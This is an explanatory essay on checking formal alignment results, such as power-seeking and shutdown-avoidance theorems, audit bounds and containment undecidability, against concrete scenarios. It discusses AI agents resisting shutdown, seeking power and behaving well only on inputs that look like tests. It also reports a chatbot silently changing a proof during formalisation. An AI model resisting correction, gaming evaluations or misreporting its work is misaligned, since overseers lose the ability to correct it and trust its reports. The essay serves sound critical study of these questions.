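# Testing Formal Results in AI Alignment with Concrete Scenarios

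## What a theorem says and what a scenario adds

AI alignment researchers study how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Some prove theorems about simplified mathematical models of an agent and its surroundings. Others describe a situation, such as a company that tests an AI model, finds nothing wrong and releases it, and ask what would happen next. A writer may retell a theorem as a story to show why it matters, or turn a story into definitions so that someone can prove something about it. Mistakes tend to arise in these conversions, and a concrete case is often the quickest way to find them.

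A formal result is a statement proved from stated definitions and hypotheses, where a hypothesis is a condition that a theorem requires before its conclusion follows. Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of a triangle's long side from the two short ones, on the hypothesis that the short sides meet at a right angle. A scenario is a described situation, real or invented, with particular agents, choices and outcomes. For example, a gardener measures two walls that share a corner and works out how much wire will stretch between their far ends. An interpretation connects the theorem to the scenario by assigning each formal term to a thing in the scenario, so that here "side" stands for a wall and "right angle" for the corner. If the corner is really 80 degrees, the hypothesis is false in this scenario and the gardener will buy too much wire, but the theorem is still true.

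Theorems about AI agents mostly use one model of choice, the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and rules for how each action changes the state. For a hospital robot that carries medicine from a storeroom to a ward, the state is the robot's location and whether it has a load, and the actions are to move, load and unload. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. For example, the robot might get one point for unloading medicine in the ward and nothing for anything else. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, such as "if empty, head for the storeroom; if loaded, head for the ward". Expected utility is the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the lift works nine times in ten, and the trip is worth one point when the lift works and nothing when it doesn't, taking the lift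 has an expected utility of 0.9.

### When the theorem and the case disagree

A standard theorem covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions and a fixed discount on later rewards. In any such MDP, some policy that depends only on the current state earns at least as much on average as any policy that also uses the past. Suppose a robot fetches medicine from a storeroom and takes it to a ward, and its programmer records only which room it is in as the state. In the corridor, the robot should turn left for the storeroom if it hasn't picked up the medicine and right for the ward if it has. A robot that remembers whether it has the medicine would do better than one that doesn't, so the theorem looks false.

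A clash like this has four possible explanations: the theorem is false, a hypothesis fails in the case, a formal term does not match the ordinary word, or the intuition about the case is wrong. With the robot, a hypothesis fails. In an MDP, the current state must determine the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and "in the corridor" does not determine whether the next visit to the ward will earn a point. Once the programmer adds the load to the state, the theorem applies and the robot gains nothing from memory. The forgetful robot is a counterexample to the application, which is a case someone thought the theorem covered but in which a hypothesis fails or a formal term does not mean what the argument needs. Counterexamples to the theorem itself, in which every hypothesis holds but the conclusion is false, are rarer.

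*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a toy example of a mismatch between a term's usual meaning and its formal definition. In the example, a library of formal mathematics defines "IsPrime" as "prime and greater than 3". Its users can correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. Anyone who reads "IsPrime" as ordinary primality will object that 2 and 3 do not. The objection is right about primes but does not refute the theorem, which covers only primes greater than 3. Alignment has many such terms. For instance, the theorems on "power-seeking" rest on a technical definition of power.

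And sometimes the intuition is wrong. A random sample of 3,000 people gives practically the same margin of error for a country of a billion as for a country of a million, because the margin depends on the sample size. Many people expect the poll to be much less accurate for the larger country.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, drew a further distinction, between global and local counterexamples, in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula. Under the formula, a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal 2; for a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6. A global counterexample refutes the conclusion, as does a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A local counterexample refutes a step of the proof, though the conclusion may still be true. The proof in the dialogue flattens the surface into a network of triangles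 and removes them one at a time, relying on the claim that each removal takes away either one edge or two edges and a corner. A pupil removes a triangle from the middle, which takes away no edges, so the proof needs repair even though the formula still holds for the cube. Lakatos also described the temptation to save a theorem by declaring that the awkward case was never a real polyhedron, which he called monster-barring. Defenders of the four lessons may be tempted to do the same, since a determined defender can nearly always blame the interpretation.

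Alignment has counterexamples of both kinds. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that safe and highly capable AI runs into mathematical barriers. One of the theorems concerns ReLU networks, which are neural networks whose units pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In Yao's theorem the robustly safe policies of such a network have measure zero, so that a random choice of the network's parameters has no chance of hitting one. Consider the smallest such network, with output

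f(x) = v · max(0, wx + b) + c,

and call an output catastrophic when it is below zero. Whenever v and c are both positive, the output never falls below c, whatever the input. That covers a quarter of the parameter space, which is a long way from measure zero.

The global counterexample also helps locate the faulty step in Yao's proof. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always push a policy's safety margin below the required level. But a policy with twice the required margin stays above that level under every small enough change. Yao's own simulation supports the counterexample. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372% fell below a looser danger threshold, whereas a set of measure zero should have contained none of them.

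### A finite audit and the policy that passes it

Another theorem in the same paper is that, for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but is catastrophic on an untested input. The theorem is correct, and its proof takes one step. It holds if there are more possible inputs than tests and the system is flexible enough to treat one untested input differently from the rest. Pick any untested input x\*, and let the policy take a catastrophic action on x\* and a safe action on every other input. This policy passes every test because x\* is not among them.

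In a scenario that illustrates the theorem, a regulator keeps a list of 3,000 questions for medical chatbots and licenses a model that answers all of them safely. Eight months later, a nurse on a night shift asks the model for a child's dose, gives the weight in pounds, and receives a lethal recommendation. The 3,000 questions are the tests, the model is the policy, the nurse's question is x\*, and the lethal advice is the catastrophic action. The theorem's hypotheses also hold, since people can ask far more than 3,000 questions and a modern model can treat each one differently.

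But the story makes the bad policy seem likely, which the theorem does not establish. Yao proves that such a policy exists, but not how probable it is that a developer who trains a model in the usual way will end up with it. For the same 3,000 questions, there also exists a policy that passes them all and is safe everywhere. One can prove just as easily that for any driving test there is a possible driver who passes it and then crashes at the first junction the examiner left out, but nobody concludes from this that driving tests are worthless. To conclude that audits do not work, one also needs a premise about which policies training tends to produce. The storyteller assumes that premise without stating it by casting the model as the bad policy.

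The order in which the tests and the policy are chosen also matters. The proof starts with the tests and then constructs a policy to fit them. An auditor can reverse this by fixing the model first and then drawing the tests at random.

### What a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose that the model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and that the auditor draws n independent tests from those same conditions. The chance that the model passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the model would pass all n tests less than one time in twenty. So passing 3,000 tests without a failure bounds the failure rate at 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds even if the number of possible inputs is infinite, because the calculation doesn't depend on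 that number.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, prove a more general guarantee of this kind. It places no limit on how flexible the system is, so it covers even Yao's made-to-measure policy, provided that the evaluators fix the system before they draw the tests. They also sample the requirements. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards, each with its own supply of examples and its own pass mark. They aim to estimate how much worse the system does on the whole population of requirements than on those it trained on. Their simplest method needs 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate this gap to within 0.1 on their scale with 95% confidence. They leave open whether the population of requirements captures what people want.

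A bound of 0.1% is also little comfort when failures are catastrophic. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could give a thousand lethal answers in that time and still meet the bound. Yao suggests that society will demand a failure rate of one in a billion from high-impact systems, and notes that at a thousand decisions a second even that rate means a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. Certifying it would take about three billion tests without a failure. This arithmetic seems a better argument against relying on tests alone than the finite-audit theorem.

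The bound fails when its hypotheses fail, and in practice they often do. If the 3,000 questions are really 30 questions in a hundred wordings each, the auditor has closer to 30 tests, and the bound rises to about 3/30, or 10%. If the developer repairs the model after each failure and runs the same list again, the tests were chosen before the model was final. If the graders overlook bad answers, a run recorded as having no failures actually had some. An attacker also changes the conditions of use, because an input that ordinary users would enter once in a century may be the first one an attacker looks for.

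The worst case is a system that can recognise tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on while they ran, so no number of clean laboratory runs would have shown what the cars emitted on the road. For language models the evidence is less direct. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues gave models further training on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of evaluation can inflate a safety score. A policy that behaves well whenever an input looks like a test is Yao's construction with a much more plausible trigger. For such a policy, 3,000 clean tests bound the failure rate only on inputs that look like tests, and the rate on all other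 inputs could be anything.

### One procedure for every program

Random tests can bound a program's failure rate, but they cannot guarantee that no bad input exists. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why. The claim that a program has a dangerous input is an existence claim ($\Sigma_1$ in logic), so one example is enough to establish it. The claim that it has none covers every input ($\Pi_1$) and therefore needs a proof, however many tests the program has passed. A better searcher finds more faults in a given number of attempts, but Kang and Kim prove that any searcher with a computable limit on its attempts will stop before finding the fault in infinitely many faulty programs.

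In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it is dangerous. They start from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose a procedure, Harm, could always tell correctly whether a given program would harm people. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a harmful act. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so Harm could be used to tell whether T halts for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible.

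The proof is sound, but the title claims much more than the proof establishes. The theorem shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program. An engineer needs an answer for only one program, or a few, and can choose which to build. For any single program and input, the correct answer is either yes or no. Finding it may be easy, hard or hopeless, and undecidability over the whole class does not determine which.

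Consider a greenhouse heater with four possible settings: off, low, medium and high. Let the program that picks the setting be as elaborate as anyone likes, even one for which nobody can tell whether it will ever halt. An engineer can still try the four settings one by one, confirm that none of them hurts anyone, and stop there. If the danger lies in the sequence of settings, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten commands, which is tedious for a person and trivial for a computer. The proof needs a harmful act among the things the program can do, and here the list has none, so a hypothesis fails. (The check covers only harm that comes through the four settings. A program that could reach the internet would have other outputs, and the engineer would have to list those too.)

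The word "contain" is also a problem, because Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some control strategy stops it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A controller that blocks everything it cannot verify as safe would fail this definition because it would block many harmless programs, but it would still keep people safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence worth having, one that could help with epidemics or climate change, must be able to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the world, so no useful restriction is available. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering and about what people will want to build, and the theorem does not support it. Großmann, who is pessimistic about alignment in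 general, also concedes that this whole family of results describes the worst case and does not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### What a proof checker guarantees

If someone has a proof of safety, a computer can check it. The best-known tool for this in mathematics is Lean, a programming language whose core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat this kind of checking as the exceptional case in which the measure of success and the goal coincide, provided the theorem is stated precisely. The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement means what its author intended, which is a matter of interpretation.

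*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean from Google DeepMind and others, describes a simple example of a faulty definition. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + x + x², and wrote that for every natural number i, the coefficient of xⁱ is odd. But in Lean every polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above the highest power are all zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem that began "if all the coefficients of f are odd" would have been true simply because no such f existed, and the kernel would have accepted its proof. The corrected definition covers only the coefficients up to the highest power.

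Testing the definition on 1 + x + x² would have exposed the error immediately. The project now asks contributors to test definitions this way, and 2,144 of its statements are small tests of this kind. Contributors have fixed 291 such misformalisations. An audit of 100 statements in one of the project's benchmark sets found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Three of these were weaker than intended, so a correct proof could have been mistaken for a bigger achievement than it was.

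Judging what counts as an error takes mathematical care too. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and mechanically confirmed 398 faults, including statements with counterexamples and statements with contradictory hypotheses. In their featured example of a missing hypothesis, the Lean version of an exercise about a linear map on a vector space omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. They call this condition essential, but the exercise needs only the fact that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, which holds in any dimension. The Lean statement is therefore true, and more general than the original.

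A formal statement can also accurately express the wrong question. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved one of Paul Erdős's problems with a proof in Lean. In Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct. He added that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

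An accepted formal proof also does not show that the written argument beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial itself is 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

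AI review does not reliably catch such slips either. In the work behind *AI4SLT* (2026), AI agents helped formalise part of statistical learning theory in Lean, and three faulty target statements survived several rounds of the AI's own checking. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which works if the curve only falls but can fail if it rises again. The agents kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing ever larger rewrites. A person found the errors by constructing explicit cases in which the statements were false.

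## Filling in a theorem's terms: the results on power-seeking

Many arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. A machine built to cure a disease and one built to calculate digits of π would both achieve less of their goals if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists survival, resources and better technology among these means, and other writers add power. Sceptics answer that this argument wrongly attributes human ambition to machines.

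Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with theorems about MDPs. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, and its title can suggest that it proves AI systems will seek power. Whether it does depends on what "power", "most", "optimal" and "shutdown" mean in the theorems, and on whether real AI systems contain anything that fits those meanings.

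### What the theorem counts

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it with an average. Take a state s, draw a reward function at random, and work out how much reward the best possible policy would collect from s onwards. The average of this amount over all the reward functions one might draw gives the power of s. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

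γ is the discount rate, which is close to 1 for a patient agent, and V\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can achieve. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change its current state. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One way leads to an off state that it can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, A, B and C, and the robot can never leave whichever room it enters. The robot is perfectly patient, so only the reward of the place where it ends up matters. If each place's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. This fits the everyday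 meaning of "power" fairly well, since the robot can do more from the corridor.

The figures depend on the distribution, though. If only the off state carried a reward, it would have the most power. To get a result that holds for every distribution, Turner and colleagues count permutations. A permutation of a reward function assigns the same rewards to the states in a different order. An option "tends to be optimal" if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour that option as favour the alternative.

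With the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them to the off state and the three rooms. The off state gets the 4 in six of these, and a room gets it in the other 18, so the robot does best to avoid shutdown under 18 of the 24 permutations. A swap explains why. Take any assignment that favours shutdown, and exchange the off state's reward with that of A, B or C. This gives three new assignments, all of which favour going on. (The fork and the corridor are states too, and the theorem also permutes their rewards. For a patient robot the share stays the same: with six distinct rewards, 540 of 720 permutations avoid shutdown.)

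For patient agents, the general theorem assumes that the two actions lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes, and that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, made by swapping the labels of some pairs of states. The action that leads to the larger set then tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents of any patience, but it requires the copy to match step by step. The robot's case doesn't meet this requirement, because the off state is one step away and the rooms are two. A robot that cared only about its next reward would compare the off state with the corridor, and would avoid shutdown under exactly half of the permutations.

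Turner and colleagues apply the patient version to Pac-Man, at a moment when a ghost will catch the player if they go left. Going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of lasting outcomes open. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

The results on power-seeking are not true by definition. An appendix describes an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. But the more powerful state is a detour for most goals, and with random rewards, going there is optimal only a third of the time.

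### From staying on to taking over

Nothing in the robot's world represents a human. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

The philosopher David Thorstad has examined this gap most closely. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that "power would help with many goals" is a much weaker claim than "many agents would pursue power". Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control.

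The theorem does not directly support any of these claims. It concerns avoiding shutdown, which is as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales as to one that wants to rule the world. Thorstad suggests that shutdown avoidance belongs later in the argument, as a reply to people who say we could simply switch off a dangerous system. That reply assumes the system is dangerous. I find this persuasive as a point about the argument's logic, though an AI that resisted correction would be a serious problem even if it never tried to take over.

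### Dreamland

Thorstad also tests the counting itself by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the robot does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The robot can move from any Dreamland state to any other, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has nine states, the robot can also stay put in any of them, and the corridor still has three rooms, then the highest of the twelve rewards falls in Dreamland under nine twelfths, or three quarters, of the permutations. The robot therefore goes to Dreamland under the same proportion of permutations as it previously avoided the off state, and it is just as harmless there as when it is off.

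Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching their agents about it. Or they could answer that an intelligent agent would notice that nine ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it gives up the counting argument. If nine states can matter no more than one, then the number of states on each side of the fork is little evidence of which way the agent will go.

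Accepting that agents would enter Dreamland may be a smaller concession than Thorstad suggests. In the model, the robot has only two actions at the fork, and nothing it does beforehand affects what happens inside Dreamland. A real machine needs electricity and hardware to count sheep, so an agent that valued counting sheep would have a reason to secure both before entering. If it preferred Dreamland to its job, it would also have a reason to misbehave until someone sent it there. Because the model leaves out these incentives, a Dreamland that worked in the model could still fail as a real safety measure.

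The other answer raises the question of whether a real design would make the nine states distinct to the agent. The count treats each state's reward as a separate number that could take any value, but people do not specify goals that way. Pac-Man earns points for eating dots, whatever else is on the screen, so many states share a reward because they share a feature. Turner later reworked the theorems for such cases by permuting feature weights instead of state rewards.

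Suppose the robot's reward depends only on its activity. It counts sheep in Dreamland, and it sorts parcels in one room, cleans in another and charges in the third. There are now four reward values to permute, one for each activity, and 18 of the 24 permutations again favour the rooms, however many states Dreamland has. If the robot sorted parcels in all three rooms, there would be only two values, and one of the two permutations would favour the rooms. The share of permutations that favour the rooms therefore depends on which differences between states can affect the agent's reward.

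So a defender of the original argument can argue that the outside world contains more of the differences a trained agent would care about than a sealed sheep-counting program does. This is plausible, but it is a premise about the goals that training produces, and it does not follow from the theorem. A designer could try to make Dreamland work by training the agent to care which sheep it counts, but a designer with that much control over the agent's goals could more simply train it to accept being switched off. Dreamland is a counterexample to the application of the theorem, not to the theorem itself, which Thorstad uses to show that agents would tend to enter Dreamland.

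### Helping or robbing an old lady

Of the 24 permutations of the robot's rewards, 18 do not favour shutdown. If the actual rewards do favour it, the designers were lucky only if those other assignments could easily have come about. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, and values the outcomes at 1 and −100. Thorstad could not easily have turned out to have the swapped values, which describe someone who mildly enjoys robbery and thinks helping old ladies is terrible.

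Adding more crimes does not change this. With blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping comes out best under 6 of the 24 permutations and a crime under 18, exactly the robot's ratio. Nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, and a longer list of possible crimes would raise the share without making Thorstad any more dangerous. (Thorstad describes the count as covering involutions, which are permutations that only exchange pairs, whereas the definition covers all permutations. The shares can differ: starting from four rewards that favour shutdown, 6 of 10 involutions avoid it. The objection works against either count.)

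Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that "most" gives every permutation equal weight, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that this may be hard. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) replies that the difficulty needs a separate argument, because a theorem that assumes nothing about the designers shows at most that they should use some judgement.

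The disagreement is therefore about training. Thorstad thinks that capable systems learn enough about morality to avoid the worst goals, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do, and experiments that let language models interfere with their own shutdown are more relevant. The example of the old lady also doesn't settle how reliably training shapes an AI's goals, because Thorstad's values came from a human upbringing, and people have much more experience raising children than training AIs.

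### Changing the environment

Another way to check an interpretation is to vary the environment slightly and see whether the theorems' hypotheses still hold. Critics did this in online discussions of the paper and found several kinds of environment that the theorems do not cover.

One of the paper's examples resembles a one-way street. If the street has four parking bays, a car can either stay in its bay or drive on to the next. It cannot leave the last bay, which stands for shutdown. With random rewards, a patient driver's power is 4/5 at the first bay and 3/4 at the second, so staying keeps more power. But the driver should stay only if the first bay has the highest reward of the four, and should drive on under 18 of the 24 permutations of the rewards, so the most common optimal choice gives up power. The hypothesis of separate outcomes fails here because a car that waits in the first bay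 can still reach all the others later.

Turner replied, also correctly, that the driver goes all the way to the last bay under only six of the 24 permutations, so patient agents still tend to avoid shutdown. The theorem about where agents end up applies to the street, but it does not imply that each step along the way tends to preserve power.

Reversible actions cause a similar problem. If the robot could return from the corridor to the fork, entering the corridor would no longer rule out the off state, so the outcomes would not be separate. Shutdown would still be the best final outcome under only six permutations, but the theorem would not cover the robot's first move. The critics and Turner also disagreed about whether the tendency still holds when each state includes a log of past actions. That dispute was about when two decision problems have the same structure.

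The other hypothesis fails if, for example, one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random. A player who dies now reaches one definite final screen, but a player who lives on cannot be certain of reaching any particular one. The outcomes of living therefore contain no copy of the outcome of dying, so the theorem does not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy.

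The tendency may still exist in a weaker form. Suppose each of the robot's three doors leads with equal probability to one of two rooms, with six different rooms in all. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the off state beats all three gambles 32.5% of the time, up from 25% when each door leads to a single room. Each gamble is worth the average of two rewards, which is less likely to be extreme than a single reward, so the off state is more likely to be the best option. If each door could lead to any of several thousand rooms, all three gambles would be worth about 0.5, and the off state would beat them nearly half the time.

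### Agents with random desires

This advantage of certainty is one of three general biases that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow identifies in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us, and represents our ignorance by giving every way the world could go an independent random value. In a one-off choice, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. But when there are three or more options, those that leave less to chance are more likely to come out best overall. Over a series of choices, Sia also tends to keep her present desires and to favour actions that give her more choices later.

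The bias towards more choices agrees with Turner and colleagues. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, since only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting. But keeping more choices open can mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she chooses again. If she picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more plans begin with playing.

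The claim that Sia would get rid of humans to keep her options open needs the same care. Gallow notes that other people tend to force decisions on an agent, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. The biases can also conflict. Plans that gain power early may be more numerous but less predictable, and in an online discussion of a draft, Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger. An act may also be unlikely even if a bias clearly favours it. For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

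Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology, but this result depends on how the values are drawn. If every possible history has an independent value, knowing the value of a world with a thousand paperclips doesn't help predict the value of a world with a thousand and one. Someone who wants paperclips gives similar values to histories with similar numbers of paperclips, and steel is useful for nearly all the best ones. Gallow's finding therefore depends on an assumption about goals as strong as the one behind counting permutations. Gallow has invited critics to say which distribution they would use instead.

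A related study, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds some truth in instrumental convergence but argues that its predictive value is limited. In many situations, no notion of power ranks the agent's options. According to the paper, predictions should be better where an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

An optimal policy is the best one possible, and trained systems rarely have one in a complicated environment. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, told Turner in an online exchange that it was a mistake to study optimal policies at all. He argued that the optimal human, judged by reproductive success, would probably be born knowing an unlimited amount of useful information, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner replied with the physicists' joke about the spherical cow, saying that one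 can start with such a cow and then ask which differences from real cows matter.

Ngo replied that some simplifications change what is being studied. An optimal policy is closer to a table of the right action for every situation than to a skill. Ngo compared Turner's model to a spherical cow of infinite weight, which would swallow the hill instead of rolling down it. Ngo also doubted that the goals agents learn would resemble reward functions picked from all possible ones.

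Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, responded to the complaint about optimality by replacing optimality with a broader condition, retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the rewards, can redirect its choices towards the larger set of outcomes. Optimality is unnecessary in the robot example, because a robot that always sought the lowest reward would also avoid shutdown under 18 of the 24 permutations. The off state has the lowest reward in only six. The theorem would not cover a robot with a fixed instruction to enter the off state, because that robot would not be retargetable.

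Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study learned goals by considering every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They call this the training-compatible goal set. The agent then reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It never visited the states ahead during training, so permuting their rewards leaves its training behaviour optimal, and the new reward function is still in the set. The swapping argument therefore works as before. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, and it is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside. With three such states, the fraction is at least three quarters.

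The result depends on what "shutdown" stands for. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent receives the off state's reward only once, but receives the reward of any state it revisits on every visit. With rewards of 1 to 4, a sufficiently patient robot would avoid shutdown under all 24 permutations, because even a reward of 1 received forever outweighs a reward of 4 received once. If the rewards were −1 to −4 instead, it would choose shutdown under all 24. Krakovna and Kramar exclude that case by assuming that no reward is negative.

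The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. It therefore does not cover a hospital robot that receives a shutdown request in an unfamiliar wing when its usual ward is down the hall. The robot might still resist shutdown, since it could go back to the ward and earn its usual reward.

The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar's example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were compatible with training, so the example shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal. But a goal picked at random would usually attach arbitrary values to unfamiliar states, whereas this agent carried over a simple pattern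 from training. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

In a note added later to the old exchange, Turner conceded Ngo's main point, that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, and called the failure to listen a serious error that had made the work much less useful. Turner also no longer treats a reward function as a statement of what a trained system wants, and now describes reward as something that shapes the network during training.

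Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function, which ranks outcomes as the agent represents them. On this interpretation, a "state" stands for an outcome that the agent distinguishes when it plans, and a permutation rearranges the values it places on those outcomes. Dreamland's nine states would then count as nine only if the agent could tell them apart and might care about the difference.

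## Checking a claim that two problems have the same structure

One dispute over the power-seeking theorems, about logs of past actions, depended on whether two decision problems had the same structure. People make such claims to save work, since a result proved for one problem may also hold for another with the same structure.

An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between two structures that preserves a stated list of relations. For example, in one game two players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This game has the same structure as noughts and crosses. If the numbers are written in a grid with the rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three different numbers from 1 to 9 do. Claiming a number therefore matches marking a square, and three winning numbers match a winning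 line.

The matching preserves whose turn it is, which moves remain and who has won. Noughts and crosses is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, and since that result depends only on those three things, the number game is a draw too. But the matching doesn't preserve the layout, and how hard the game is for a child depends on the layout. A six-year-old can spot a threat in noughts and crosses at a glance, but would struggle to see that an opponent with 2 and 6 needs a 7.

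A reader can check a claim that two problems have the same structure by writing down which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, listing the relations that this matching preserves, and asking whether the disputed conclusion depends only on those relations. Two concrete cases help with the last step. If they agree on every listed relation but the conclusion is true in only one of them, the conclusion also depends on something missing from the list.

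### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each must either confess or stay silent. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) uses a version in which each serves one year if both stay silent and nine years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence by a year whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves nine years instead of the one they would have served by staying silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners.

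The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has a gentler story with the same structure. Bill owns a blue cap but would rather have a red one, while Rose owns a red cap but would rather have a blue one. For each of them, two caps are better than one, and a cap of either colour is better than none. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Giving the cap away matches staying silent, which game theorists call cooperating, and keeping it matches confessing, or defecting. With the choices matched this way, each player ranks the four outcomes in the same order in both stories. That ranking is enough to show that each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and that both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

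Other conclusions depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their ranking. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 1 and 0 to each player, from best to worst, and both get 3 if they cooperate. If the players choose independently, they cannot both average more than 3. Raising the best outcome from 4 to 10 leaves the ranking unchanged, but if each player now tosses a coin to decide, all four outcomes are equally likely and each player averages 3.5. Advice about tossing coins therefore carries over from one dilemma to another only if the matching preserves the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order.

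### Newcomb's problem

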